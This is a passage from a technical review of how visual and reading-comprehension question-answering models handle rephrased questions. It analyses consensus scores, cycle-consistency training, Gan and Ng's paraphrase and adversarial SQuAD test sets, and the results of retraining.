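The scores can't be the share of groups with at least k right answers, though Shah and colleagues' table caption could be read that way. It describes CS(k) as non-zero only if the model answers at least k rephrasings correctly. Under that definition, the average of the four columns would equal the share of all answers that were right. For BAN the average is 51.3%, but its VQA accuracy over the originals and rephrasings together is 58.1%. VQA accuracy is the average credit per answer, and the share of answers that earn some credit can't be lower than that. The same is true of the other six rows.

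CS(1) passes this test under the stated definition. It should be somewhat higher than VQA accuracy because it gives full credit to answers that VQA accuracy credits only in part, and it is 6.5 to 6.9 points higher in all seven rows. The problem is therefore probably in CS(2), CS(3) or CS(4).

A copying error is another possibility, and the paper contains at least one discrepancy of that kind. Shah and colleagues report in the text that cycle consistency raised Pythia's CS(4) by 8.08 points, but in their table that is BUTD's gain, and Pythia's is 4.81. If the text were right, Pythia + CC would have a CS(4) of 47.57 and its row would fit the formula, but the MUTAN, Pythia and BAN rows would still be unexplained.

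On the dataset's web page, Shah and colleagues refer readers to a "VQA-Eval repository" for the code that computes the score. Neither the page nor the paper mentions the mismatch.

### What later scores suggest

*Contrast and Classify* (Kant, Moudgil and colleagues, 2021) reports all four values of the score for eleven versions of a newer model, a transformer trained on VQA v2.0 with extra rephrasings made by translating questions into another language and back. All eleven sets of values fit the formula, which shows that it gives sensible results on this dataset. They aren't independent confirmations, though, because the versions differ only in the details of their training. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023) defines the score the same way, as the share of subsets in which all the answers are correct.

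The same arithmetic gives the full breakdown of groups for any row that fits. The table compares the transformer trained in the ordinary way on the enlarged data with the three 2019 rows that fit.

| Model | None right | One right | Two right | Three right | All four right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD (2019) | 11.9% | 27.3% | 2.1% | 24.3% | 34.5% |
| BUTD + CC (2019) | 21.9% | 3.1% | 23.9% | 8.5% | 42.6% |
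| BAN + CC (2019) | 19.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% | 14.3% | 48.2% |
| Transformer (2021) | 20.2% | 6.8% | 8.0% | 12.7% | 52.4% |

The rows for BAN + CC and the transformer look plausible. In most groups, the model gets every question right or every question wrong, as one would expect if most questions are easy or hard for it in any wording. The remaining groups are spread fairly evenly between these extremes.

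BUTD's row is much stranger, even though it contains no negative share. It implies that BUTD mixed right and wrong answers in about 54% of groups, often getting one or three of the four wordings right but hardly ever two. It is hard to see why a model would behave like that, so the 54% is probably wrong as well. Fitting the formula is necessary, but it isn't enough to show that a row's figures are right.

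The same oddity appears in scores reported elsewhere. *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2020) reports consensus scores for BUTD and three other models on a version of VQA-Rephrasings re-split to match a dataset whose common answers change between training and testing. All four models' scores fit the formula, but BUTD's imply that 22.7% of groups had exactly two right answers and only 0.4% had exactly one.

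Some evidence suggests that the CS(4) scores reported for the 2019 baselines are too low. Kant and colleagues trained their own simpler version of Pythia with the back-translated questions. Its VQA accuracy was 63.1%, lower than the 65.8% that Shah and colleagues report for the original, yet its CS(4) was higher, at 47.87 compared with 39.49. The extra training data could explain a gain, but adding the same data raised the transformer's CS(4) by only 0.54 points. The transformer encodes questions with a pretrained BERT and so may have benefited less from rephrasings, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

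The breakdowns also suggest that the published CS(4) scores for the four 2019 baselines are too low. They imply that exactly three answers were right in 24% to 30% of groups for these baselines, compared with 12% to 14% for the transformer and 13% for the rebuilt Pythia. If the true CS(4) scores were higher, the share with three right would fall and the negative shares would disappear. Later methods would also have gained less over the 2019 baselines than they appeared to. Kant and colleagues reprint the Pythia and BAN scores without comment. In their table, the four figures for Pythia with back-translated data are also identical to those for BAN + CC, presumably because of another copying error.

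The transformer's scores are a better guide than the 2019 baselines to how often wording decides whether an answer is right. They imply that 25% to 29% of groups had both right and wrong answers, depending on the version. That is still a lot for a newer, more accurate model that had trained on rephrasings. The figure leaves out groups in which the model gave several different wrong answers, or several different answers that each matched an annotator.

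### The accuracy drop in a later test

The accuracy figures are simple averages over the two sets of questions, so an error in counting subsets for the consensus score could not affect them.

In *Deep Neural Networks for Visual Reasoning* (2022), a BUTD-type model scored 62.4% on the original questions and 54.7% on the rephrasings, a drop of 7.7 points, compared with 10.3 for a similar model in 2019. The later version scored within a point of the earlier one on the original questions but 3.5 points higher on the rephrasings, so two versions of one design can perform almost the same on standard questions and still differ noticeably on reworded ones. The exact drop for any one model in 2019 is somewhat uncertain, but roughly 8 to 12 points is a reasonable summary for models of that generation.

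## How does training a model to ask and answer its own rephrasings work?

Training a VQA model on rephrasings can make its answers more consistent, but paying people to reword all 443,757 training questions in VQA v2.0 would be expensive. Shah and colleagues avoided extra human annotation by adding a question generator, a second network that writes new questions during training. The VQA model has to answer each new question with the correct answer to the original one. They call this cycle consistency because the process goes from a question to an answer, then to a new question and another answer.

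### One training example

Suppose an image shows an apple, the question Q is "What fruit is shown in the picture?" and the correct answer A is "apple". Training then has three steps:

1. The VQA model F reads the image and Q and predicts an answer A′. This is a probability for every candidate answer, such as 0.7 for "apple" and 0.2 for "pear".
2. The generator G takes A′ and the image and writes a question Q′, such as "What kind of fruit is that?"
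3. F reads the image and Q′ and predicts an answer A″, this time with a probability of, say, 0.5 for "apple".

Training adjusts both networks to reduce a total loss:

L_total = L_F(A, A′) + λG × L_G(Q, Q′) + λC × L_cycle(A, A″)

L_F is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that F gave to the correct answer. Here it is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. L_cycle is the same calculation for the generated question, −ln 0.5, or 0.69. L_G measures how badly G predicts the original question. At each position in Q, G receives the words so far and should give a high probability to the next word.

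Shah and colleagues set λG to 1.0 and λC to 0.5, so an error on a generated question counts half as much as the same error on the original. If L_G were 1.20, the total loss for this example would be 0.36 + 1.20 + 0.5 × 0.69, or about 1.9.

L_cycle compares A″ with the correct answer, not with A′. If it used A′, F could reduce the loss by giving the same wrong answer twice. The same copy of F answers both questions, so what it learns from Q′ also affects how it answers Q.

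### Where the idea came from

Cycles were already common in machine translation. In *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, Xia, He and colleagues (2016) had one model translate an English sentence into French and another translate it back. They rewarded both models when the original sentence was a probable translation of the French, and added a small reward if the French looked natural. These rewards don't require a correct French translation to compare against, so the models could learn from untranslated text in either language.

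Xia and colleagues' method produced large gains. Starting with models trained on 10% of the available sentence pairs, it scored 27.50 for French-to-English translation on BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with a human reference. Ordinary training scored 22.27 with the same 10% and 27.49 with all the pairs.

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) distinguishes this use of unlabelled text from training both directions on labelled pairs with an extra loss term that links their probabilities. In *Question Answering and Question Generation as Dual Tasks*, Tang, Duan and colleagues (2017) took a similar approach to questions about text, training a model that answers questions alongside one that generates them. *Dual Ask-Answer Network for Machine Reading Comprehension* (2018) used one network for both tasks. Shah and colleagues'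 method also relies on labelled data, since every cycle starts from a question with a known answer. It can therefore give F new questions, but no new images or human answers.

Li, Duan and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to images in *Visual Question Generation as Dual Task of Visual Question Answering*. Their network, iQAN, is a version of MUTAN that uses shared parameters to infer either an answer from an image and a question, or a question from an image and an answer.

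Unlike a translation, which keeps nearly all the content of the original sentence, the answer "yes" keeps almost nothing of the question. Li and colleagues considered it nearly impossible to recover the expected question from such an answer, so for their main tests they kept only questions that began with "what", "where" or "who". On those, training in both directions raised accuracy from 50.72% to 51.49%. On the whole of VQA v2.0, accuracy rose only from 54.83% to 54.97%, and three partial versions of the method did worse than ordinary training.

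A question generator can also help after training. In *iVQA*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2017) took a VQA model's three highest-scoring answers and used a generator to calculate how probable the actual question would be given each one. Combining these probabilities with the VQA model's scores raised accuracy on VQA v2.0 from 57.85% to 58.86%. Most of the gain came from questions with numerical answers, where accuracy rose from 34.94% to 38.71%.

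### What the generator receives

To handle answers like "yes", Shah and colleagues gave G the attended image features as well as the answer. These features are the weighted average of region vectors that F used to answer Q. If Q was about a bed, most of the weight should be on the bed, which makes G more likely to generate a question about the bed than about the wall behind it.

G also receives all the probabilities in A′ instead of a single answer, because Shah and colleagues wanted G to learn how F's confidence relates to the question. For instance, if the probability is split between "white" and "beige", the question was almost certainly about a colour.

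Inside G, two linear layers turn the image features and the probabilities into vectors of 300 numbers. G adds these vectors and random noise together, and a recurrent network then generates the question one word at a time.

Both inputs carry information about Q because F read Q before producing them. Q′ is therefore generated from more than an image and an answer, which is why it may be a rephrasing of Q.

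Shah and colleagues also tried giving Pythia's question generator image features without attention. The generated questions were worse, and CS(4), the share of groups in which the model answers all four wordings correctly, rose by only 3.58 points. With attention, CS(4) rose by 8.08 points according to their text but 4.81 according to their table, so attention may have added 4.5 points or only 1.2.

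### The gate and the late start

G doesn't always produce a suitable question. If it wrote "What color is the apple?", L_cycle would train F to answer "apple". Shah and colleagues therefore added a gate, which passes a generated question to L_cycle only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

- F answers Q′ with the correct answer to Q.
- The encoding of Q′ has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the encoding of Q. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

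They also left L_cycle out of the loss for the first 5,500 training iterations. Early in training, neither network produces sensible output, and Shah and colleagues warn that the two could "cheat" by settling on useless outputs together. For example, G might write the same meaningless phrase whenever the answer was "apple", and F might learn to answer "apple" whenever it saw that phrase. L_cycle would then be low even though F had learned nothing about real questions. Xia and colleagues took a similar precaution by starting with translation models that already worked and only gradually replacing the sentence pairs with untranslated text.

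It isn't clear how this kind of cheating would arise in Shah and colleagues' method, because Q′ is a string of words and ordinary training can't send an error signal back through the choice of a word. Xia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to get around this. Shah and colleagues don't explain whether L_cycle changed G at all. If it didn't, G couldn't have learned a code from it, and the late start would mainly have protected F from G's poor early questions.

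### What each part added

Shah and colleagues added the parts one at a time and measured accuracy on the VQA v2.0 validation set:

| Version | BUTD | Pythia | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.05% | 65.78% | 66.04% |
| With the question generator | 65.38% | 65.39% | 66.27% |
| With L_cycle on every generated question | 60.84% | 62.08% | 64.96% |
| With the gate | 65.53% | 66.03% | 66.77% |

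Answering the generated questions left all three models 1.1 to 4.2 points worse than ordinary training without the gate, but 0.25 to 0.73 points better with it. On test-dev, one of the official test sets, the final gains were 1.30 points for BUTD, 0.45 for Pythia and 0.23 for BAN.

The evidence that the generator helps on its own is weaker. Shah and colleagues write that it slightly improved every model, but Pythia's validation accuracy fell by 0.39 points. For BUTD, the generator alone produced 0.33 points of the final 0.48-point gain.

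They give two reasons why learning to generate questions might help a model answer them. It should teach the model how images, questions and answers fit together, and it should leave less room for shortcuts. For the second reason, they cite Liu and colleagues, whose results offer some support. A generator given only the answer ranked a correct question first among 24 candidates 14.6% of the time, and adding the image raised this to 28.4%. A VQA model given only the question scored 48.8%, and adding the image raised this only to 57.8%.

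All these gains are small, and Shah and colleagues give one figure per version without repeated training runs. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute a change of 1.3 points in their own image model to normal variation between runs. The drops of about 4 points for BUTD and Pythia without the gate are harder to explain as chance.

Shah and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the late start is crucial, but they include no version without it. They also don't report consensus scores for the intermediate versions, so any gain in consistency could have come from answering the generated questions or from learning to generate them.

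### How much steadier did the models become?

The table compares the models before and after training with the full method.

| Model | CS(4) | Gain in CS(4) | Accuracy on rephrasings | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTD | 34.47 → 42.55 | 8.08 | 51.22% → 52.58% | 10.29 → 9.86 |
| Pythia | 39.49 → 44.30 | 4.81 | 54.20% → 55.65% | 9.88 → 8.87 |
| BAN | 39.87 → 48.18 | 8.31 | 55.87% → 56.59% | 9.10 → 9.28 |

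Accuracy on the rephrasings rose by only 0.7 to 1.5 points, or roughly one more right answer in every hundred. Accuracy on the originals rose by 0.4 to 0.9 points, so the drop in accuracy from originals to rephrasings hardly changed, and for BAN it grew slightly.

CS(4) can rise much more than accuracy if a model's right answers become concentrated in fewer groups, as BAN's scores imply they did. The share of its answers that earned some credit rose only from 64.9% to 65.8%, but the share that were right and belonged to a group with at least one wrong answer fell from 25.0% to 17.6%. If these figures are accurate, BAN still failed on nearly as many questions as before, but was much less likely to get one wording right and another wrong.

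However, the published CS(4) scores for the ordinary models are probably too low. If CS(4) is the only wrong figure in BAN's original row, it must have been at least 41.8 to fit the formula, which would limit the gain to 6.4 points. Neither of Pythia's two rows fits, so its gain is even less certain. CS(2) and CS(3), which credit pairs and sets of three, also rose by 3.4 to 5.0 points for all three models. The method probably made the models steadier, but by less than the 8 points Shah and colleagues report for BUTD and BAN.

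They also show examples in which the retrained Pythia attended to the right part of the image for every wording, and report that the retrained models were somewhat better at predicting their own errors.

### Are the generated questions rephrasings?

Shah and colleagues measured how closely the questions from Pythia's generator matched human-written ones. Their scores included BLEU-4, which counts shared sequences of up to four words, and CIDEr, which gives more weight to distinctive sequences.

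| Generator | Questions | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All types | 0.208 | 1.714 |
| Pythia with cycle consistency | All types | 0.226 | 1.843 |
| Li and colleagues | "What", "where" and "who" only | 0.320 | 2.222 |
| Pythia with cycle consistency | "What", "where" and "who" only | 0.339 | 2.301 |

Pythia's generator scores higher in both comparisons, but the comparison with Liu and colleagues isn't fair. Shah and colleagues present all four rows as results on the VQA v2.0 validation set, but the scores they list for Liu and colleagues are identical to those in Liu and colleagues' own paper, which come from 5,000 images in the first VQA dataset. Pythia's generator may also have had an advantage in both comparisons. If it received attended features during this test, as it did in training, it had clues about the question it was supposed to match, while the other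 two generators had only the image and the answer.

A high score isn't necessarily good for robustness. A generator that copied Q word for word would get a perfect score and the lowest possible L_G, but F would get the same question twice. A useful Q′ has to change the wording of Q and keep its meaning, and no part of the loss rewards doing both. L_G penalises any new wording, and L_cycle only rewards getting the same answer. Kant and colleagues later used questions from this generator and found that it "fails to produce a diverse set of rephrasings", so they switched to back-translation.

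The examples in *Supplementary Material Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* suggest that the type of answer makes a big difference:

| Answer | Generated questions for one image |
|---|---|
| Apple | What fruit is shown in the picture? / What kind of fruit is that? |
| Red | What color is the door? / What is the color of the door? |
| One | How many chairs are in the room? / How many beds are present? |
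| Yes | Is the bed made? / Is the wall white? / Does the desk look messy? |

The questions for "apple" are rephrasings of each other, as are those for "red", but the questions for "one" and for "yes" only share an answer. The original questions aren't shown, so each generated question could still be close to its original. For example, "Is the wall white?" may have come from a question about the wall.

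Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their generator, which received no clues about the original question. For a picture of a teddy bear and the answer "couch", it produced "where is the bear?" and "what is the teddy bear sitting on?". For a picture of children and the answer "no", it produced "are the children eating?" and "is the child wearing a hat?".

The results without the gate are better evidence that many generated questions weren't rephrasings. If nearly all of them had kept the original's meaning, training on them should not have lowered BUTD's score by 4 points. Some of the bad questions may have come from F's mistakes. For example, if F answers "What fruit is shown in the picture?" with "red", as if the question were about colour, G may then write "What color is the fruit?", and L_cycle would train F to answer that new question with "apple".

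A generated question can be useful even if it isn't a rephrasing. If the wall is white, "Is the wall white?" with the answer "yes" is a good new training example. Li and colleagues tested this by training a model on part of their data and, for the rest, keeping only the answers and generating the questions.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% of the real questions | 33.60% |
| The same, plus generated questions for the other 90% | 37.83% |
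| 50% of the real questions | 46.68% |
| The same, plus generated questions for the other 50% | 47.51% |

These questions helped without any filter, perhaps because Li and colleagues had excluded yes/no questions and generated the rest from correct answers. The benefit was much smaller when the model already had half the real questions. Shah and colleagues' models had all of them, so generated questions probably could not help much just by adding more data. The approach makes most sense where real questions are scarce. The survey *From Image to Language* (2023) describes a related approach in which Zeng and colleagues generated questions and answers from video descriptions and used them to train models that answer questions about videos.

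Shah and colleagues also tried to make F attend to the same parts of the image for both questions, by adding a loss term that penalised differences between the attention weights for Q and Q′. This lowered the validation accuracy of Pythia with cycle consistency by 1.34 points, leaving it below ordinary Pythia, even though the wording of a question shouldn't change which part of the image matters. Shah and colleagues suspect that so many loss terms are hard to minimise together. Another possible reason is that some of the generated questions weren't rephrasings. If Q is about the bed and Q′ is about the wall, F ought to attend to different regions.

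### What can a model learn from questions it already answers correctly?

The gate removes a generated question if F answers it wrongly and its encoding is far from the original's. Many of these questions are presumably bad, but the gate can also remove a real rephrasing that F answers wrongly. Suppose Q is "How many parking meters do you see?" and G writes "Do you know how many parking meters there are?". If F answers "yes" and the two encodings differ enough, the gate removes the question, even though it is the kind F needs training on.

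The gate is also weak on yes/no questions. If the original answer is "yes", a generated question about something else can pass whenever F answers "yes" to it. If that answer is wrong for the new question, training still uses it as the correct answer and reinforces the mistake.

Even so, F can learn something from questions it already answers correctly. Suppose the correct answer is "apple", and F gives it a probability of 0.40 and "pear" 0.35. The cross-entropy is 0.92, and raising the probability of "apple" to 0.90 would reduce it to 0.11. Training therefore widens the gap between the two answers, which makes it less likely that a new wording will make "pear" more probable than "apple".

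Some questions that F answers incorrectly still meet the similarity condition. In these cases, F encodes Q and Q′ almost identically, so if it answered Q correctly, a tiny change in the encoding was enough to flip its answer. Correcting such flips should directly improve consistency.

In both cases, F becomes more consistent on wordings it already handles or nearly handles. This could explain why the consensus scores rose more than accuracy did. It would also explain why accuracy on the human rephrasings rose so little. People often restructured the whole sentence, and the gate would tend to remove generated questions like these if F failed on them. Shah and colleagues don't report how many generated questions passed the gate, or under which condition, so this explanation remains untested.

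## What happens when questions about a text passage are rephrased?

Shah and colleagues' generator worked from an image and an answer, whereas Gan and Ng trained a network for reading comprehension that rewords the question itself. Gan and Ng used it to test and retrain SQuAD models. They built two sets of rephrased questions from the SQuAD development set. The first has 1,062 questions with slight changes of wording, and three models scored 2 to 4 points lower on these than on the originals. The second is an adversarial set of 56 questions that Gan and Ng rewrote by hand, using words that appear near a wrong answer in the passage. The models scored 25 to 45 points lower on those.

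### Rephrasing around a suggested phrase

To get several rewordings of one question, Gan and Ng gave their network both the question and a word or phrase that the new question should contain. The network is a transformer, like BERT, with an added mechanism for copying words from the original question.

Each training example needed an original question, a suggested phrase and a target question. Gan and Ng took these from two collections of question pairs, WikiAnswers and the website Quora. WikiAnswers has over 22 million pairs and often gives several rewordings of one question, but many of its pairs don't match well. Gan and Ng dropped short questions and any pair that a similarity model scored below 0.7, then sampled about 350,000 of the rest. The Quora pairs are usually closer in meaning, and using each one in both directions gave about 280,000 more examples.

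The suggested phrase always appears in the target question but not in the original. For example, WikiAnswers pairs "what nutrients do green peppers have in them?" with "what nutrients does a green pepper contain?", so "contain" can serve as the suggestion. Gan and Ng left some suggestions blank so the network could rephrase a question without one.

They then rephrased SQuAD questions in three steps:

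1. They looked up every stretch of up to six words in PPDB, a database of millions of phrases with similar meanings, and collected the alternatives as suggestions.
2. They gave the network the question with one suggestion at a time.
3. They scored each new question for similarity to the original, using a separate pretrained model, and kept those above 0.95.

One original question was "the european court of justice cannot uphold measures that are incompatible with what?" In one rephrasing, "incompatible" became "inconsistent". In another, "cannot uphold" became "has not been able to uphold", which describes what the court has done instead of what it may do. The answer in the passage would be the same.

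### How good were the rephrasings?

Gan and Ng had two crowdworkers rate each of 3,000 generated questions on a scale from 1 to 5. In 78.1% of cases, the workers agreed or strongly agreed that the new question meant the same as the original, and in 78.6% that it was fluent English. So roughly one in five generated questions was a doubtful rephrasing, even with the strict similarity filter.

A rephrased question entered the mild set only if both workers judged it equivalent to the original. If several rephrasings of one question passed, Gan and Ng picked one at random. Fluency was not a condition, so the set may contain some awkward English. Gan and Ng did not have people answer the rephrased questions, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

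The filter and the human check tend to keep small edits, whereas the rephrasings in VQA-Rephrasings often restructure the question. That may be one reason accuracy drops less on the mild set than the 9 to 12 points in VQA. The two tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison can't show whether text models were more robust to rephrasing than image models.

The questions in the mild set don't seem to have been unusually hard before they were rephrased. BERT got 83.62% of the 1,062 questions right by exact match in their original wording, compared with 84.02% of the whole development set.

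### Scores on the mild set

| Model | Exact match, original → rephrased | Drop (points) | F1, original → rephrased | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.62 → 79.85 | 3.77 | 90.78 → 87.63 | 3.15 |
| DrQA | 67.33 → 65.25 | 2.08 | 76.25 → 74.25 | 2.00 |
| BiDAF | 67.80 → 63.84 | 3.96 | 76.85 → 73.51 | 3.34 |

BERT was much more accurate than DrQA but lost more. In VQA, the more accurate models had lost less.

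F1 fell nearly as much as exact match, which suggests that most of the lost answers were quite different from the correct ones. If the main cause had been answers that merely started or ended in a different place, F1 would have fallen much less.

In one of Gan and Ng's examples, a small change in a question's wording led the model to a wrong answer. The passage explains that, according to the second law of thermodynamics, nonconservative forces lead to more random conditions in closed systems. When the question asked for the law "associated with" closed system heat exchange, the model answered "Second law of thermodynamics". When "associated with" became "related to", it answered "nonconservative forces", which is not a law.

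### How many answers flipped?

BERT answered 888 of the 1,062 original questions correctly and 848 of the rephrasings, a net loss of 40. The net loss doesn't measure how many answers changed between right and wrong, because answers that became right offset those that became wrong.

The share of questions on which BERT changed between right and wrong can only be narrowed to between 3.8% and 36.5%. The lower figure applies if 40 answers went from right to wrong and none went the other way. The upper figure applies if all 174 questions that BERT first got wrong became right and 214 that it first got right became wrong. The true share is probably much nearer the lower figure, because the edits were so small. The full flip rate, which also counts changes from one wrong answer to another, could be higher. Gan and Ng released the questions, so anyone who runs a model on them can count the flips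 directly.

How far the drops can be trusted also depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong. If rephrasing had no overall effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and n changes would usually produce a net difference of no more than about 2√n. BERT had at most 388 changes, which gives a threshold of about 39, so its net loss of 40 is hard to attribute to chance even if all 388 occurred. DrQA's net loss of 22 exceeds the threshold only if fewer than 121 answers changed, and BiDAF's net loss of 42 does so only if fewer than 441 changed. Gan and Ng call all three drops significant but report no statistical test, and the evidence for DrQA is weaker than "significant" implies.

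### The hostile set and the year 1963

For the hostile set, Gan and Ng tried to exploit SQuAD models' tendency to match words between the question and the passage. They read through SQuAD questions to find ones whose passage contained a second candidate of the same type as the answer, such as another year. They then reworded the question using the words around that candidate if the result was natural.

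Gan and Ng give an example from a passage about *Doctor Who*. According to the passage, 826 instalments "have been televised since 1963", and, starting with a 2009 special, the series "was filmed in 1080i for HDTV". Asked "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?", the model correctly answered 2009. When they changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", the model answered 1963.

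The table lists the words that each version of the question shares with each sentence.

| Question | Shared with the 1963 sentence | Shared with the 2009 sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Doctor, Who | in, HDTV |
| Rewritten | since, Doctor, Who, been, televised | in, HDTV |

The original question shares two words with each sentence, and "begin" also means nearly the same as "Starting" in the 2009 sentence. The rewritten question loses that link and shares five words with the 1963 sentence. It also begins with "Since what year", while the passage has "since 1963", so a model that picks the year after a matching word would choose 1963. Only the word "HDTV" rules out that answer. A person would notice it, but a model that counts matching words gives it no more weight than "been".

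The effect on the scores was large:

| Model | Exact match, original → rewritten | Right answers out of 56 | F1, original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 82.14 → 57.14 | 46 → 32 | 89.31 → 63.18 |
| DrQA | 71.43 → 39.29 | 40 → 22 | 81.02 → 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 75.00 → 30.36 | 42 → 17 | 81.55 → 38.30 |

Each of the 56 questions is worth 1.8 points. BERT lost at least 14 of its 46 right answers, and BiDAF lost at least 25 of its 42. Those losses are too large to be due to chance, even with so few questions. F1 fell about as far as exact match, as one would expect if the models were picking entirely different names or dates.

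These scores don't estimate how often users would get a wrong answer, because Gan and Ng chose only questions that had a tempting wrong answer and rephrased them to steer models toward it. Still, the wording is natural, and anyone might use "televised" about a television series without having seen the passage.

### Is word matching really the cause?

Gan and Ng designed the hostile set around word matching, and the models failed on it as they would if they relied on word matching. However, Gan and Ng did not test the models on equally heavy rewrites of the same 56 questions that used words found nowhere near a wrong answer, so some of the drop in performance might come from heavy rewriting in general. They also don't report having anyone else check that the 56 questions kept their meaning.

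Tests that change the passage but not the question provide further evidence. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a sentence to SQuAD passages that shared many words with the question but didn't answer it. *Improving Lexical Embeddings for Robust Question Answering* (Xu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with the question "Who did Kubiak take the place of after Super Bowl XXIV?" BERT correctly answered "Elway", but changed its answer to "Jeff Dean" when the passage included an added sentence saying that Crowton took the place of Jeff Dean after "Champ Bowl XXV". In the paper's tests, the added sentences cut the F1 of BERT-base, the smaller of the two standard versions of BERT, from 87.3 to 52.9. Awkward rewording can't explain that loss, since the question was unchanged.

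Gan and Ng object that such added sentences wouldn't appear in real passages. Their hostile set avoids this problem by using only text already in the passage. Together, the two tests are good evidence that word matching caused most of the failures on the hostile set.

This explanation fits the mild set less well. In the thermodynamics example, neither "associated" nor "related" appears in the sentence that contains both candidate answers, so the rephrasing did not change the number of matching words. Such flips probably happen when two answers have almost equal scores.

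### Retraining with 25,000 generated questions

Gan and Ng suspected that the SQuAD training data has too few ways of asking the same thing. So they used their network to rephrase training questions, added 25,000 of the rephrased questions to the data with their original answers, and retrained each model.

They did this separately for the two test sets. For the mild set, they used the same steps as before but lowered the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.9, which added more varied questions but also more bad ones. Nobody checked these questions. About a fifth of the questions above 0.95 had been doubtful, so the share of doubtful ones was probably higher among the added questions.

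Unlike the gate that Shah and colleagues used for VQA, this filter compares only the two questions, so it can't discard a good rephrasing just because the model answers it wrongly.

For the hostile set, the suggestions came from the passage itself. A program identified the answer's type, such as a date or a person, found sentences that contained something else of the same type, and took noun and verb phrases from them. The similarity threshold was only 0.83, because a question with such a phrase forced into it may look quite unlike the original. For many of these questions, the best-matching sentence doesn't contain the answer, so counting matches becomes a less reliable way to reduce the loss when a model is trained on them.

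The table gives the number of exact matches on each test set. "Before" and "after" refer to retraining.

| Model | Mild set: original wording | Mild set: rephrased, before → after | Hostile set: original wording | Hostile set: rewritten, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 888 | 848 → 859 | 46 | 32 → 39 |
| DrQA | 715 | 693 → 715 | 40 | 22 → 23 |
| BiDAF | 720 | 678 → 703 | 42 | 17 → 22 |

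After retraining, BERT regained 11 of the 40 questions it had lost on the mild set, BiDAF 25 of 42 and DrQA all 22. Gan and Ng don't report the retrained models' accuracy on the original wordings of the 1,062 questions, so the accuracy drop from rephrasing after retraining is unknown.

On the hostile set, BERT's exact match rose from 57.14% to 69.64%, a gain of seven questions. DrQA's rose from 39.29% to 41.07%, a gain of only one question. BiDAF got five more questions right, but still answered fewer than half of the rewritten questions correctly.

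Retraining also slightly lowered scores on the full development set of 10,570 ordinary questions:

| Model | Exact match before | After training for the mild set | After training for the hostile set |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.02 | 83.76 | 83.33 |
| DrQA | 69.04 | 68.74 | 67.93 |
| BiDAF | 67.67 | 67.49 | 66.23 |

After training for the mild set, each model correctly answered about 20 to 30 fewer of the 10,570 ordinary questions, a very small loss. After training for the hostile set, DrQA correctly answered about 117 fewer ordinary questions and one more hostile question, while BiDAF answered about 152 fewer ordinary questions and five more hostile ones. Training for the hostile set is worthwhile only if users often happen to use words that appear near a wrong answer, and Gan and Ng didn't measure how often they do.

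The same network, using the same database, produced both the mild test questions and the extra training questions, so part of the gain could come from the models getting used to the network's style. The result would be more convincing if the retrained models had also improved on rephrasings written by people, but Gan and Ng didn't test that. They also don't report whether training for one of their sets helped with the other.

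### Do generated questions help if they aren't rephrasings?

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, argued that developers rarely know in advance which kinds of question a model will get wrong. They wanted training data that would improve robustness without imitating a particular test. Their generator picks out phrases in a passage that could be answers and writes a question for each. It uses random variables to produce many different answers and questions from one passage. They generated 432,000 question-answer pairs and trained BERT-base first on those, then on SQuAD.

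Crowdworkers who rated samples of the question-answer pairs found about a quarter of the questions impossible to understand and about 30% of the answers wrong. But the questions were more varied than SQuAD's, 58% of which are "what" questions.

BERT-base improved from 85.7 to 86.7 F1 on the mild set and from 50.2 to 59.0 on the hostile set. The gain on the hostile set amounts to about five questions. The model's score on ordinary test questions also rose, from 83.5 to 84.5, whereas Gan and Ng's retrained models had lost a little on these. Three other sets of generated questions, made with other researchers' methods, raised the hostile score by 1.6 to 6.3 points, and two of them slightly lowered the mild score.

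Shinoda and colleagues treat the scores of Gan and Ng's retrained BERT (88.6 on the mild set and 73.9 on the hostile set) as upper bounds, since its training data imitated the tests. They aren't true upper bounds for BERT-base, because Gan and Ng's BERT scored 87.6 on the mild set before retraining, higher than BERT-base did with any of the generated sets.

Xu and colleagues tried to make the model's internal representation less sensitive to individual words. During training, their method picks about one word in ten and replaces its vector with the average of the vectors of a few similar words. The model processes the original and the altered text side by side, and the loss has an extra term:

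L = L_span + λ × L_context

L_span is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong start and end of the answer. L_context is the squared difference between the representations of the two texts, taken from a random sample of the model's layers, and λ was 1. The model can lower L_context by relying less on the exact word and more on its surroundings.

Rychalska and colleagues had found that swapping a word for the one with the closest vector often changes the meaning of a question, so a model that learns to ignore such swaps might become overstable. The tests with added sentences show no sign of this, and on the harder one, BERT-base's F1 rose from 52.9 to 57.0.

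On the mild set, the method added 1.0 point of F1 for BERT-base and 0.5 for BERT-large. On the hostile set, it added 4.2 points for BERT-base, but exact matches rose only from 29 to 30 for BERT-base and stayed at 42 for BERT-large. When Xu and colleagues changed only the words in the question, BERT-base got 33 right and BERT-large got 41. They warn that scores fluctuate on a set this small.

### A larger model did better than any retraining

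The two later studies make it possible to compare models that had no special training against rephrasing. All the scores are F1.

| Model, ordinary training | Mild set: original → rephrased | Hostile set: original → rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| BiDAF (Gan and Ng) | 76.9 → 73.5 | 81.6 → 38.3 |
| DrQA (Gan and Ng) | 76.3 → 74.3 | 81.0 → 48.9 |
| BERT-base (Shinoda and colleagues) | not reported → 85.7 | not reported → 50.2 |
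| BERT-base (Xu and colleagues) | 88.0 → 85.3 | 88.9 → 56.6 |
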